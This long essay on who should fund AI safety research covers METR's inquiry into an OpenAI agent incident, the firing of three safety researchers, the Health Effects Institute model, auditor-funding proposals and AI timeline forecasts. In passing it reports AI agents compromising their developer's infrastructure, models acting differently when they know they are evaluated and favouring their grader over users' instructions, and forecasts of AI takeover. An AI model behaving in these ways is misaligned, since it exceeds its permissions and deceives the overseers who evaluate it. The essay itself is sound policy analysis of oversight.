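OpenAI was more generous than it had to be. The original plan was for a two-day visit. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI twice invited the team back and gave it more data. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions at some length. METR thought the extra data greatly improved the report.

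OpenAI's redactions were limited, but they affect how well readers can check the work. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states at the top that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text says so. Readers have to trust METR on this because they can't see what is missing.

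METR says in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that it knew an unpleasant experience could discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It acknowledges that these concerns affected its judgments in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, although it stands by its substantive conclusions. OpenAI did not need to threaten anyone to have this influence. When the NFL withheld its money, NIH could use public funds instead, but METR had no other source for OpenAI's records.

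The free credits also affected the method. The team had far too much material to read, so it relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out, and it warned that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. Unlike money, an in-kind contribution can thus become part of the evidence.

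METR has called for much broader inquiries. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and to judge whether the planned remedies would work. OpenAI's terms excluded those questions, whose answers are the most likely to reveal an expensive mistake. The narrow first inquiry had a practical reason, since OpenAI's staff were still investigating. A full investigation could take weeks or months, and METR accepts that smaller inquiries can give the public basic facts sooner.

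### The dismissed researchers

By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it described a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It did not give details or connect the decision to METR.

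The researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and added that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

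Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and believed senior staff supported the work. He thinks OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three also deny leaking information to the press about the monitoring of a new OpenAI model.

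Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company has good reasons to protect confidential information, especially about powerful models, and a safety researcher can break confidentiality rules like anyone else. But the letter also argues that employees who don't know what they may tell an outside evaluator will probably tell it less, which would be true even if OpenAI's decision was justified. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside evaluators. They feared that the company would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had not abandoned its safety commitment.

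OpenAI has continued to work with METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR as one of four outside assessors, with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.

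In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but the pilot seems much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI commentator Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and mentions a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

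Apollo's terms with OpenAI are a negotiated compromise. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information is missing, but OpenAI would still decide which statements by its staff could serve as evidence.

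### Where company and public interests overlap

AI companies are also harmed when their systems are unsafe. OpenAI reported that its agents compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure in the days after the Hugging Face break-in. Such a company wants to know what went wrong for much the same reason as the public, and it would gain little from researchers who reported only good news.

Some companies publish bad news about their models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier joint work with OpenAI, including a finding that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated or overseen. In another joint study, as training went on, models increasingly favoured what they thought their grader wanted over their users' instructions. These results cast doubt on OpenAI's own tests and training methods. By contrast, Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew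 of no published Facebook study of a failed intervention against hate speech.

Such publications are good evidence that OpenAI does not suppress all its unfavourable findings. Outsiders can't tell what proportion it releases, because they don't know how many it has. A company may also gain from disclosing a problem that all its rivals share, since this makes it look candid without putting its products at a disadvantage.

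Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, explained its grant to the Alignment Project by saying "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*). This is the opposite of industrial selection if the company does support people whose assumptions it dislikes. Checking whether it does would require the failed applications and the scores each donor gave them, as well as the published list of awards.

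Researchers have mixed views about company involvement. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 specialists in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Three of the interviewees questioned the rigour or neutrality of research by companies, and one said that companies have a business reason to make their models seem extremely robust. But interviewees valued companies' talented staff and their data on how very large numbers of people use AI. Bak-Coleman and colleagues oppose completely separating industry and academia, because researchers would lose data and companies would be slower to use academic ideas.

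### Findings that companies may not want

How much a donor's interest matters depends on the consequences of the result. A better alignment method would usually give the company that uses it a more reliable product and the public a safer one, so a donor has little reason to steer money away from methods that work. Company money is easiest to defend for this kind of research, which appears to make up most of the Alignment Project's work.

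The interests diverge again when the method has to be evaluated. A company would like to know whether the method works, but also to tell customers and regulators that it has solved the problem. Sponsors in the Cochrane review were in a similar position because they paid for tests of their own products. In AMP, later clinical trials would expose a mistaken result about a drug target, but an alignment method has no such final trial, so an error in the company's favor could last much longer.

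Companies have the least reason to support research that could justify regulation, delay or liability. For example, a researcher might ask whether a common training practice makes models more deceptive, whether a company missed warnings before an accident, or whether a six-month delay would have prevented it. A clear answer could force the company to retrain a model or pay damages, or cause it to fall behind a rival. Even a company that valued the answer would have an incentive to fund a different study first.

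Companies can also use the research they fund as a reason to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues recall that a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, and they compare this with recent arguments against AI laws. Companies can ask for more evidence in good faith, and a law based on a mistaken theory could do harm. But the request is a problem when the same companies control the records needed to produce that evidence. Casper and colleagues therefore think that the first AI rules should help outsiders identify and study risks.

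A public funder could reasonably accept company money for research on alignment methods and use other sources, such as taxes, independent philanthropy or a compulsory fee on the industry, to pay for studies of company conduct. This funding would not give researchers access to a company's training records or unreleased models, which would require the company's permission or a law granting access.

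## The Health Effects Institute as the closest precedent

Since 1980, vehicle makers have helped pay for research on the harm their exhaust may do. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit in Boston, organises the research. Its other main sponsor is the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates the same companies. Some of the results have supported stricter limits on air pollution, so HEI is the strongest example of an industry usefully paying for research into its own harms.

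### How the institute arose

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, and required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. EPA and the industry were on bad terms, and each used science to defend its position. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, Greenbaum (2022), then president of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), calls this "dueling, defensive science" and says it did not advance understanding. In 1978 and 1979 the head of EPA and the companies' chief executives looked for a way to produce results that both sides would trust, and HEI opened in 1980. Its charter, quoted in Watson (1988), *Project History and Organization*, limits it to "research and testing relating to the health effects of emissions from motor vehicles", though it has since studied other sources of pollution.

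The 1977 law probably explains much of the companies' willingness to pay for HEI, though it did not create the institute. They had to test their emissions anyway, and EPA might have distrusted any tests they ran themselves. A joint institute spread the cost and gave them results that EPA would find hard to dismiss. EPA also gained credible results, and it saved money. By 1986 it was sharing the cost with 24 vehicle and engine makers and getting two dollars' worth of research for each federal dollar, according to *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by GAO, Congress's auditors.

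### From a question to a published report

Both the EPA administrator and the main industry sponsors must approve HEI's board of directors, so neither side can fill it with allies. The board then appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors.

Every five years, the Health Effects Institute (HEI) writes a research plan. This is the sponsors' main opportunity to say what they want to know, but HEI consults other groups too. For the 2020–2025 plan, these included scientists, environmental groups, and state and international agencies.

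According to the record of EPA's latest grant on HigherGov, a website that tracks government awards, HEI expects to issue one call for applications a year, each leading to four to eight studies. Outside experts and the research committee each review the applications, and the committee chooses and supervises the studies. The board gives final approval after checking how the committee made its choice.

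When a study ends, the researchers may publish in any journal, but they must also give HEI a report of every analysis they did. This keeps them from reporting only the striking results. The review committee then examines the report. Its members had no part in choosing the study, so they have no earlier decision to defend and can more easily say that it was weak. HEI publishes the report with the committee's commentary on its strengths and weaknesses, whether the findings are positive or negative. HEI can see all the underlying data during the review, and it tries to make data and methods available to other researchers.

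HEI takes no position on policy. Greenbaum explains that the board feared that if it did, people would read each new result as support for a position HEI had already taken. He also says HEI would have failed if nobody used its work to make better decisions.

These rules would have prevented most of what went wrong in the trial of moderate drinking, because HEI's sponsors can ask for research on a subject but have no part in selecting, supervising or reviewing the studies. The rules are also stricter than those of the Alignment Project, which lets each funder score the proposals.

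### The reanalysis of two air pollution studies

In its best-known work, HEI checked other people's research. In 1993 the Harvard Six Cities Study found that people in the most polluted of six American cities died at a higher rate than people in the cleanest, even after the researchers allowed for smoking and other differences. In 1995 a much larger study using records from the American Cancer Society (ACS) found a similar pattern. Both studies linked the deaths to fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. In 1997 EPA relied on the two studies when it set its first limits on these particles.

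The limits could be expensive, and industry groups and members of Congress questioned whether the studies were reliable. They wanted other scientists to have the data, but the records contained private information about the participants. As a compromise, HEI could choose a team to see all the data and publish only the results. According to Greenbaum, EPA, industry and Congress all called for the reanalysis.

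HEI held a competition and selected a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team first compared samples of the data with the original questionnaires and death certificates, and repeated the original calculations. It then tried other statistical methods and added factors that the first researchers had not considered, such as other pollutants and the economic conditions of each city. The main results appeared in 2000:

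| Study | Participants | Extra deaths in the most polluted place, original study | Same figure, reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 8,111 adults, followed for 14–16 years | 26% | 28% |
| American Cancer Society | about 295,000 adults in 50 urban areas, followed for about 7 years | 17% | 18% |

(Each percentage compares the death rate in the most polluted city or area with the rate in the least polluted.)

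The reanalysis confirmed findings that were costly for industry. The team also found that the link between fine particles and deaths was stronger among people with less education, and that sulphur dioxide was associated with deaths too, so fine particles may not have been the only cause. Because the team studied the same participants as the original researchers, it could find errors and fragile methods but could not correct for any differences between those participants and other Americans.

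The case is a good but imperfect test of HEI's independence from its sponsors. Power stations and factories also emit fine particles, so vehicle makers would have borne only part of the cost of the new limits. The result also did not end the political argument. In 2013 a House of Representatives committee subpoenaed EPA for the data from the same two studies.

HEI has continued to publish findings that its funders may not like. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes a study led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University, which found that national limits on vehicle exhaust have probably reduced harm to newborn babies. Local measures against traffic congestion seemed to make little difference. In HEI's energy programme, a team led by Meredith Franklin of the University of Toronto found that oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around its study sites. HEI's supporters include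 ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil and gas industry's trade association.

### Criticisms of the institute

Much of the praise for HEI comes from HEI itself. GAO reviewed HEI independently, and officials from both EPA and industry told its auditors that the research was credible, objective and of high quality. But HEI had completed only four of its 49 projects by then, so the officials had little finished work to judge.

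GAO also found a possible drawback of independence. Scientists who keep their sponsors at a distance may produce sound research on questions that the regulator does not need answered. EPA considered at least 44 percent of the research highly relevant to current regulation and policy, so up to 56 percent may have been less useful to it. GAO advised HEI and EPA to talk more openly so that they could agree on more of the projects.

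The five-year plans address this problem, but they give the sponsors influence over the agenda. A company can't reject a researcher it dislikes, but it can argue for subjects that are unlikely to embarrass it. EPA can argue for the subjects companies would rather avoid, if it wants to know the answers. The arrangement works best when the regulator and the industry have different interests. According to HigherGov, one of the official goals EPA attached to its latest grant is "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs". That is a legitimate aim for a government, but an agency that shares the industry's aims is a weaker counterweight to it.

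HEI also seems to separate sponsors from review less strictly in practice than Greenbaum's summary suggests. The roughly 20 reviewers listed for the energy programme in 2025 include one scientist each from ExxonMobil, the American Petroleum Institute and EPA. Industry scientists may know more than academics about how an oil well operates, but a critic of the oil industry could reasonably object to their presence.

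### The budget and federal cuts

HEI is small, and it has been spending more than it receives. The annual report gives these figures for its income:

| Source | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Industry | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| Other | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |
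| Total | $13.0 million | $13.3 million |

HEI spent $15.7 million in the second year. Over the two years together, its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million.

The total does not show the change in who pays for the original programme. EPA's grants for air pollution research fell by almost half, while industry's contributions hardly changed. If all of industry's money went to that programme, its share of the two sponsors' contributions rose from about 55 to 70 percent. The new EPA grant, which began in September 2025, is worth $15 million over five years. The 2015–2020 grant was worth $25 million, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). EPA's contribution has therefore fallen from about $5 million a year to $3 million, before allowing for inflation.

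HEI still depends heavily on the federal government, because EPA's energy contracts have replaced the lost grants. EPA's payments made up 56 percent of HEI's income in the year to June 2025. Without them, HEI would have had $5.9 million to cover $15.7 million of spending. A future administration that wanted less pollution research could harm HEI more than any single car company could.

### What AI lacks

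In most places, AI companies have no legal duty like the one that brought vehicle makers to HEI. The nearest American equivalent is an Illinois law of July 2026, which will require the largest developers to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risks from 2028. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes this law and several other measures. Under a law California passed in September 2026, the state will approve qualified evaluators, but developers don't have to use them. Connecticut has a pilot scheme with up to five approved organisations. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months.

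Like the Clean Air Act, the Illinois law could lead companies to share the cost of one respected body, since they must pay for an audit anyway. This is more likely if other states accept that body's work. But an audit usually checks a company's claims and practices, whereas the 1977 law required companies to find out whether their products harmed people. An AI company could pass an audit of its safety procedures even if nobody knew whether they prevented harm.

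AI also has no regulator that matches the industry's research funding. The UK AI Security Institute pays into the Alignment Project, but it can't fine a company or stop it from releasing a model. The AI Safety Fund has no government backer. EPA both funded HEI and had the power to act on its findings, which gave companies a reason to care whether the research was sound.

The largest difference may be in what outsiders can measure. A scientist can sample roadside air without asking Ford and compare the readings with death records. In the dispute over the Harvard and ACS studies, the researchers held the confidential records and industry demanded access. In AI, the companies hold most of the records, and outsiders need their permission to see them.

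*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Auditors could rule out important deception by the company only at the highest level. The paper describes the lowest level as the best of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible. An AI version of HEI could therefore have an impeccable board and two independent committees and still reach a wrong conclusion because a company had withheld the decisive document.

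HEI's experience with confidential data is more encouraging. Krewski's team showed that a trusted body can inspect private records and publish conclusions that outsiders accept. An HEI-like body could do the same with AI companies' confidential records if it could get them.

### An industry-backed institute for children's safety

Some harms from AI are easier for outsiders to observe. A researcher can open an account as a teenager and record what a chatbot says about suicide or violence. Common Sense Media, a non-profit known for its age ratings of films and games, has launched the Youth AI Safety Institute to do this kind of testing. Duffy reports in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* that the institute starts with a budget of $20 million a year, about one and a half times HEI's income. Its funders include the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic and Pinterest,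 as well as the Walton Family Foundation and other philanthropists.

The institute's staff will try to provoke harmful behaviour from the leading models and will publish guides for parents. They will also write benchmarks that companies can use to test their own products. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, hopes for a "race to the top" in which companies make their products safer to improve their standing.

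Common Sense Media says that funders will have no say in the Youth AI Safety Institute's operation or research. HEI's sponsors accept a similar limit, which HEI reinforces in two ways. Two parties that have often disagreed must approve its board, and HEI publishes a second committee's criticism of each study. The Youth AI Safety Institute has an advisory board of people from technology, medicine and education, but no government funder to balance the companies.

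The Youth AI Safety Institute compares its work to car crash tests. In the United States, the best-known independent crash tests are paid for by insurers, who lose money when cars are dangerous. The institute takes money from companies whose products it may rate badly. If it gives ChatGPT or Claude a poor rating and keeps its funding, that will be better evidence of independence than any statement at the launch. Common Sense Media has already published critical assessments of several AI products, including ChatGPT. The institute's tests will also go out of date faster than crash tests, since a company can change a model every few weeks.

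### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would write safety standards for their own industry. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the work was under way (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

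The planned standards authority for frontier AI is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on behalf of the industry. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) lists its planned tasks: setting standards for testing models before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has said how the authority would punish companies that break its rules. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business. It is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An AI version without the SEC would lack the part of the model that makes membership matter.

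The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, so the weakness is not entirely their choice. The plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. According to 李's Chinese summary of the reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. 李 also writes that the working group had not decided whether the new body should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, which some members thought had too few resources.

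HEI's founders included the regulator and its adversaries in the industry, whereas the standards body would begin with three companies that broadly agree. Some people in the industry fear that its rules could keep out competitors, especially developers of open models. The initial assessments would probably not cover Meta. Standards written by experts at the leading companies could still be better than none, and a government could later make them compulsory. But a researcher who wanted to show that a standard was too weak would need funding from somewhere else.

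### Auditors chosen by the companies

The six companies that signed the voluntary White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The White House said they agreed on 3 December to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They should have minimum internal standards for controlling their models by 31 January 2027, and they will aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

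An auditor hired this way has a reason to be lenient. Suppose a company pays an auditor $2 million a year and would normally keep it for five more years. A harsh report that ended the relationship would cost the auditor $10 million in fees. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk.

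Reputation provides some protection, since nobody would value the opinion of an auditor known to approve everything, but it was not enough at the rating agencies or at Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from an AI company. They also recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

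### Fees paid into a common fund

The companies could pay into a fund that chooses their auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spent $19 billion would pay $9.5 million, and one that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million, nearly four times HEI's annual income. An independent non-profit would run the fund and move auditors to a different company after a set period.

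Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. They cited the AI Safety Fund's independent administrator as a precedent, but the Forum now runs that fund itself. Their plan also depends on the companies agreeing to it. Any company could stop paying by leaving, and the company with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to leave.

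Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose a fee required by law. One public or independent body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect the fees, assign an evaluator to each company and pay for the work. Neither the companies nor the evaluators could help govern the administrator. A company would thus pay for its assessment but could not choose the assessor or punish it by withholding the next contract. Kalkar and colleagues take parts of the design from existing arrangements, including HEI:

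| Arrangement | Who pays | What limits the payer's influence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| US board that oversees company auditors | Public companies and brokers, by law | The SEC oversees the board and its fees | Requires legislation |
| Reviews ordered by the UK's financial regulator | The firm under review | The regulator can choose the reviewer | The firm sometimes chooses instead |
| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about deleted posts | Meta, through a trust that began with $130 million | Meta can't take the money back | Only Meta can refill the trust |
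| HEI | EPA and vehicle makers | Separate committees select and review studies | Either sponsor can reduce its payments |

Besides paying for routine audits, the fund Kalkar and colleagues propose would reserve money for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto that work. This is the closest equivalent in any of the AI proposals to HEI's reanalysis, because someone could check a disputed result without first persuading a sponsor to pay. Another part of the fund would provide open grants for better testing methods, which would bring it closer to HEI's main work, which is research.

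Compulsory fees can also give companies influence over the agency they fund. American drug companies have paid fees towards FDA reviews of their products since 1992, and Kalkar and colleagues cite this as an example of an industry paying for checks on its own products. But every five years the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry, and Congress then has to renew the fees. An agency that needs the money has a reason to keep the companies satisfied. A permanent fee set by a formula would give AI companies fewer chances to bargain, although they could still lobby Congress to change it.

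A fund could also spend its money badly. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria and institutions for certifying AI evaluators don't exist yet, and they propose phasing in requirements as testing methods improve. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and could benefit from such a fund, which is a reason to examine their cost estimates and eligibility rules carefully. It doesn't weaken the case against letting the company that pays choose its evaluator.

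## Whether the research can finish in time

A fund with sound rules can still deliver its results too late. In medicine, delays lead to deaths, but a tuberculosis vaccine that arrives in 2031 instead of 2029 should still work against much the same bacterium. An AI safety method that arrives two years late may apply to models nobody uses any more, or companies may have already built the systems it was meant to make safe.

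### Schedules in the two fields

Scientists from NIH and the companies spent more than two years refining AMP's goals and writing its research plans before it launched in February 2014, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *NIH, Industry and Non-Profits Join Forces to Speed Validation of Disease Targets* (2014). The first projects were then to run for three to five years, so more than seven years could pass between the first talks and the last results. Those results would give the companies only better drug targets, and turning an early discovery into an approved drug takes well over a decade.

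The AI funds have been quicker. The UK AI Security Institute opened applications for the Alignment Project's first round on 30 July 2025 and closed them on 10 September. Its calendar allowed one week to assess expressions of interest, four weeks for full proposals and three to five weeks for decisions, which were due between 5 and 19 November. The institute announced the 60 awards in February 2026, about three months after those dates, although it may have told applicants earlier. The calendar was probably too optimistic for a round that drew more than 800 applications and 101 full proposals, but the selection still took less than seven months.

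The AI Safety Fund started at a similar speed and then slowed. Its first grants came six months after its launch in October 2023. The Frontier Model Forum then lists a November 2024 update on a coming funding opportunity and a further set of grantees on 11 December 2025, 26 months after the launch.

AI companies replace their best models faster than either fund can complete a round of grants. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme director David Dalrymple describes a trend over the previous 12 months across "the last four or five frontier models". At that pace, two or three new models would appear while the Alignment Project chose its grantees, nine to eleven during the AI Safety Fund's 26 months, and about 30 during the seven years that AMP needed.

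Some research stays useful after a new model is released. A mathematical proof stays true, and a training method may work on several generations of models. Research on faults specific to one model is more likely to lose its value, because the company may have withdrawn the model by the time the paper appears. Even a method that should last needs retesting on each new model, and few academic grants include money for that.

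### Two forecasts

How much time the research has depends on when advanced AI arrives, and informed people disagree about that by more than a decade. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has some of the shortest timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

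Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the increase. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was below 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the conclusion.

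The same group's forecasts have changed a lot within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the group thought that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. A funder who planned around the February figure would have had to revise the plan before the end of the year.

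Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. His median for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The dispute is mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data. If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, a company might make ten years' progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is weak and gives it a 10–20 percent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent.

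The two dates are for different events. AI could surpass people at AI research years before it can do every job, so Erdil would presumably expect the first to happen before 2040. Erdil's timelines also seem to have shortened. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked why fully automating remote work should take another 30 years. Erdil's current median is about 14 years away.

Other forecasters have changed their minds since METR's report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several of the new forecasts. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months at the present pace, and he wants a pause until alignment and security have improved. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain.

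### The chance of finishing first

A funder can use these forecasts to estimate the chance that a project will finish before the AI in question arrives. Let *M* be the median wait in years, meaning the AI has an even chance of arriving within *M* years. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the probability that it has still not arrived halves every *M* years, so a project lasting *t* years has a 0.5^(*t*/*M*) chance of finishing first.

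Lifland and colleagues' forecast implies an *M* of about a year or less, and Erdil's implies 14 years. Someone who takes the short forecasts seriously but expects some delay would use an *M* of 2 years.

| Length of project | *M* = 1 year | *M* = 2 years | *M* = 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 71% | 84% | 98% |
| Two years | 25% | 50% | 91% |
| Seven years (AMP, including its planning) | 0.8% | 9% | 71% |
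| Twelve and a half years (a new type of vaccine) | less than 0.1% | 1% | 54% |

If *M* is 14, a funder could copy AMP's schedule and probably finish in time. If *M* is 2, the same programme would very probably finish too late, but a two-year project would have an even chance of finishing in time.

If late results were worth nothing, the formula implies that a seven-year programme would have to be 2^(5/*M*) times as valuable as a two-year one to be an equally good choice. That is about 1.3 times for an *M* of 14, 5.7 times for an *M* of 2 and 32 times for an *M* of 1. Administrative delay counts as much as slow research. A three-month delay in announcing grants reduces every project's chance of finishing first by about 8 percent if *M* is 2, and by about 16 percent if *M* is 1.

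A constant yearly chance is a simplification. Lifland and colleagues expect the risk to be concentrated in the next year or so, and if nothing had happened by 2029, they would presumably conclude that their model was wrong and expect a longer wait. A funder can account for part of this uncertainty by giving equal weight to an *M* of 1 and an *M* of 14. That funder should expect a two-year project to finish first 58 percent of the time and a seven-year programme 36 percent. Almost all of the 36 percent comes from the possibility that Erdil is right, so anyone who starts a seven-year programme now is betting on long timelines.

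Research that finishes late can also have value. A long programme can publish useful data in its second year, and AI systems that do research could build on human work even after they surpass it. But some results have a deadline. A company that wants to check whether such systems are trustworthy needs a method before it hands its research over to them.

### How COVID-19 research moved so fast

The response to COVID-19 is the best evidence that medical co-funding can be fast. On 10 March 2020, the day before WHO declared a pandemic, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the payments company Mastercard launched the COVID-19 Therapeutics Accelerator to find treatments. Gates and Wellcome promised up to $50 million each and Mastercard's charitable fund up to $25 million, according to Mastercard (2020). Mastercard sold no medicines, so it had no product of its own to favour.

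The first $20 million in grants followed 20 days later, according to Mastercard's *COVID-19 Therapeutics Accelerator Awards $20 Million in Initial Grants* (2020). By then the British government had added £40 million and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, $25 million. The COVID-19 Therapeutics Accelerator's *Investments Made* (2020) puts the total awarded by 26 October at more than $98 million. In under eight months, the donors had awarded more than nine times the AI Safety Fund's entire budget.

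The donors managed the Accelerator jointly and accepted that they would lose money on treatments that failed. They could pay grantees in any country. Some of the money went to Gates MRI, the Gates Foundation's own subsidiary, after the Accelerator consulted or merely informed its core donors, according to the COVID-19 Therapeutics Accelerator. An outside committee might have questioned that choice, but its review would have taken time.

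Fast grants did not always produce fast results. The Accelerator funded early work on the malaria drugs chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, including COPCOV, a trial that was meant to test whether they prevented infection in at least 40,000 health workers and other people at risk. According to *Approval delays in multi-country COVID-19 trials*, the researchers discussed the idea in the week WHO declared an international emergency and had their funding by mid-March, but then had to wait for approval in one country after another. The funders had promised initial results by the end of 2020. Schilling, Mukaka and colleagues published the results in September 2024, in *Evaluation of hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine for the prevention of COVID-19 (COPCOV)*. Another trial had dropped its hydroxychloroquine treatments in July 2020.

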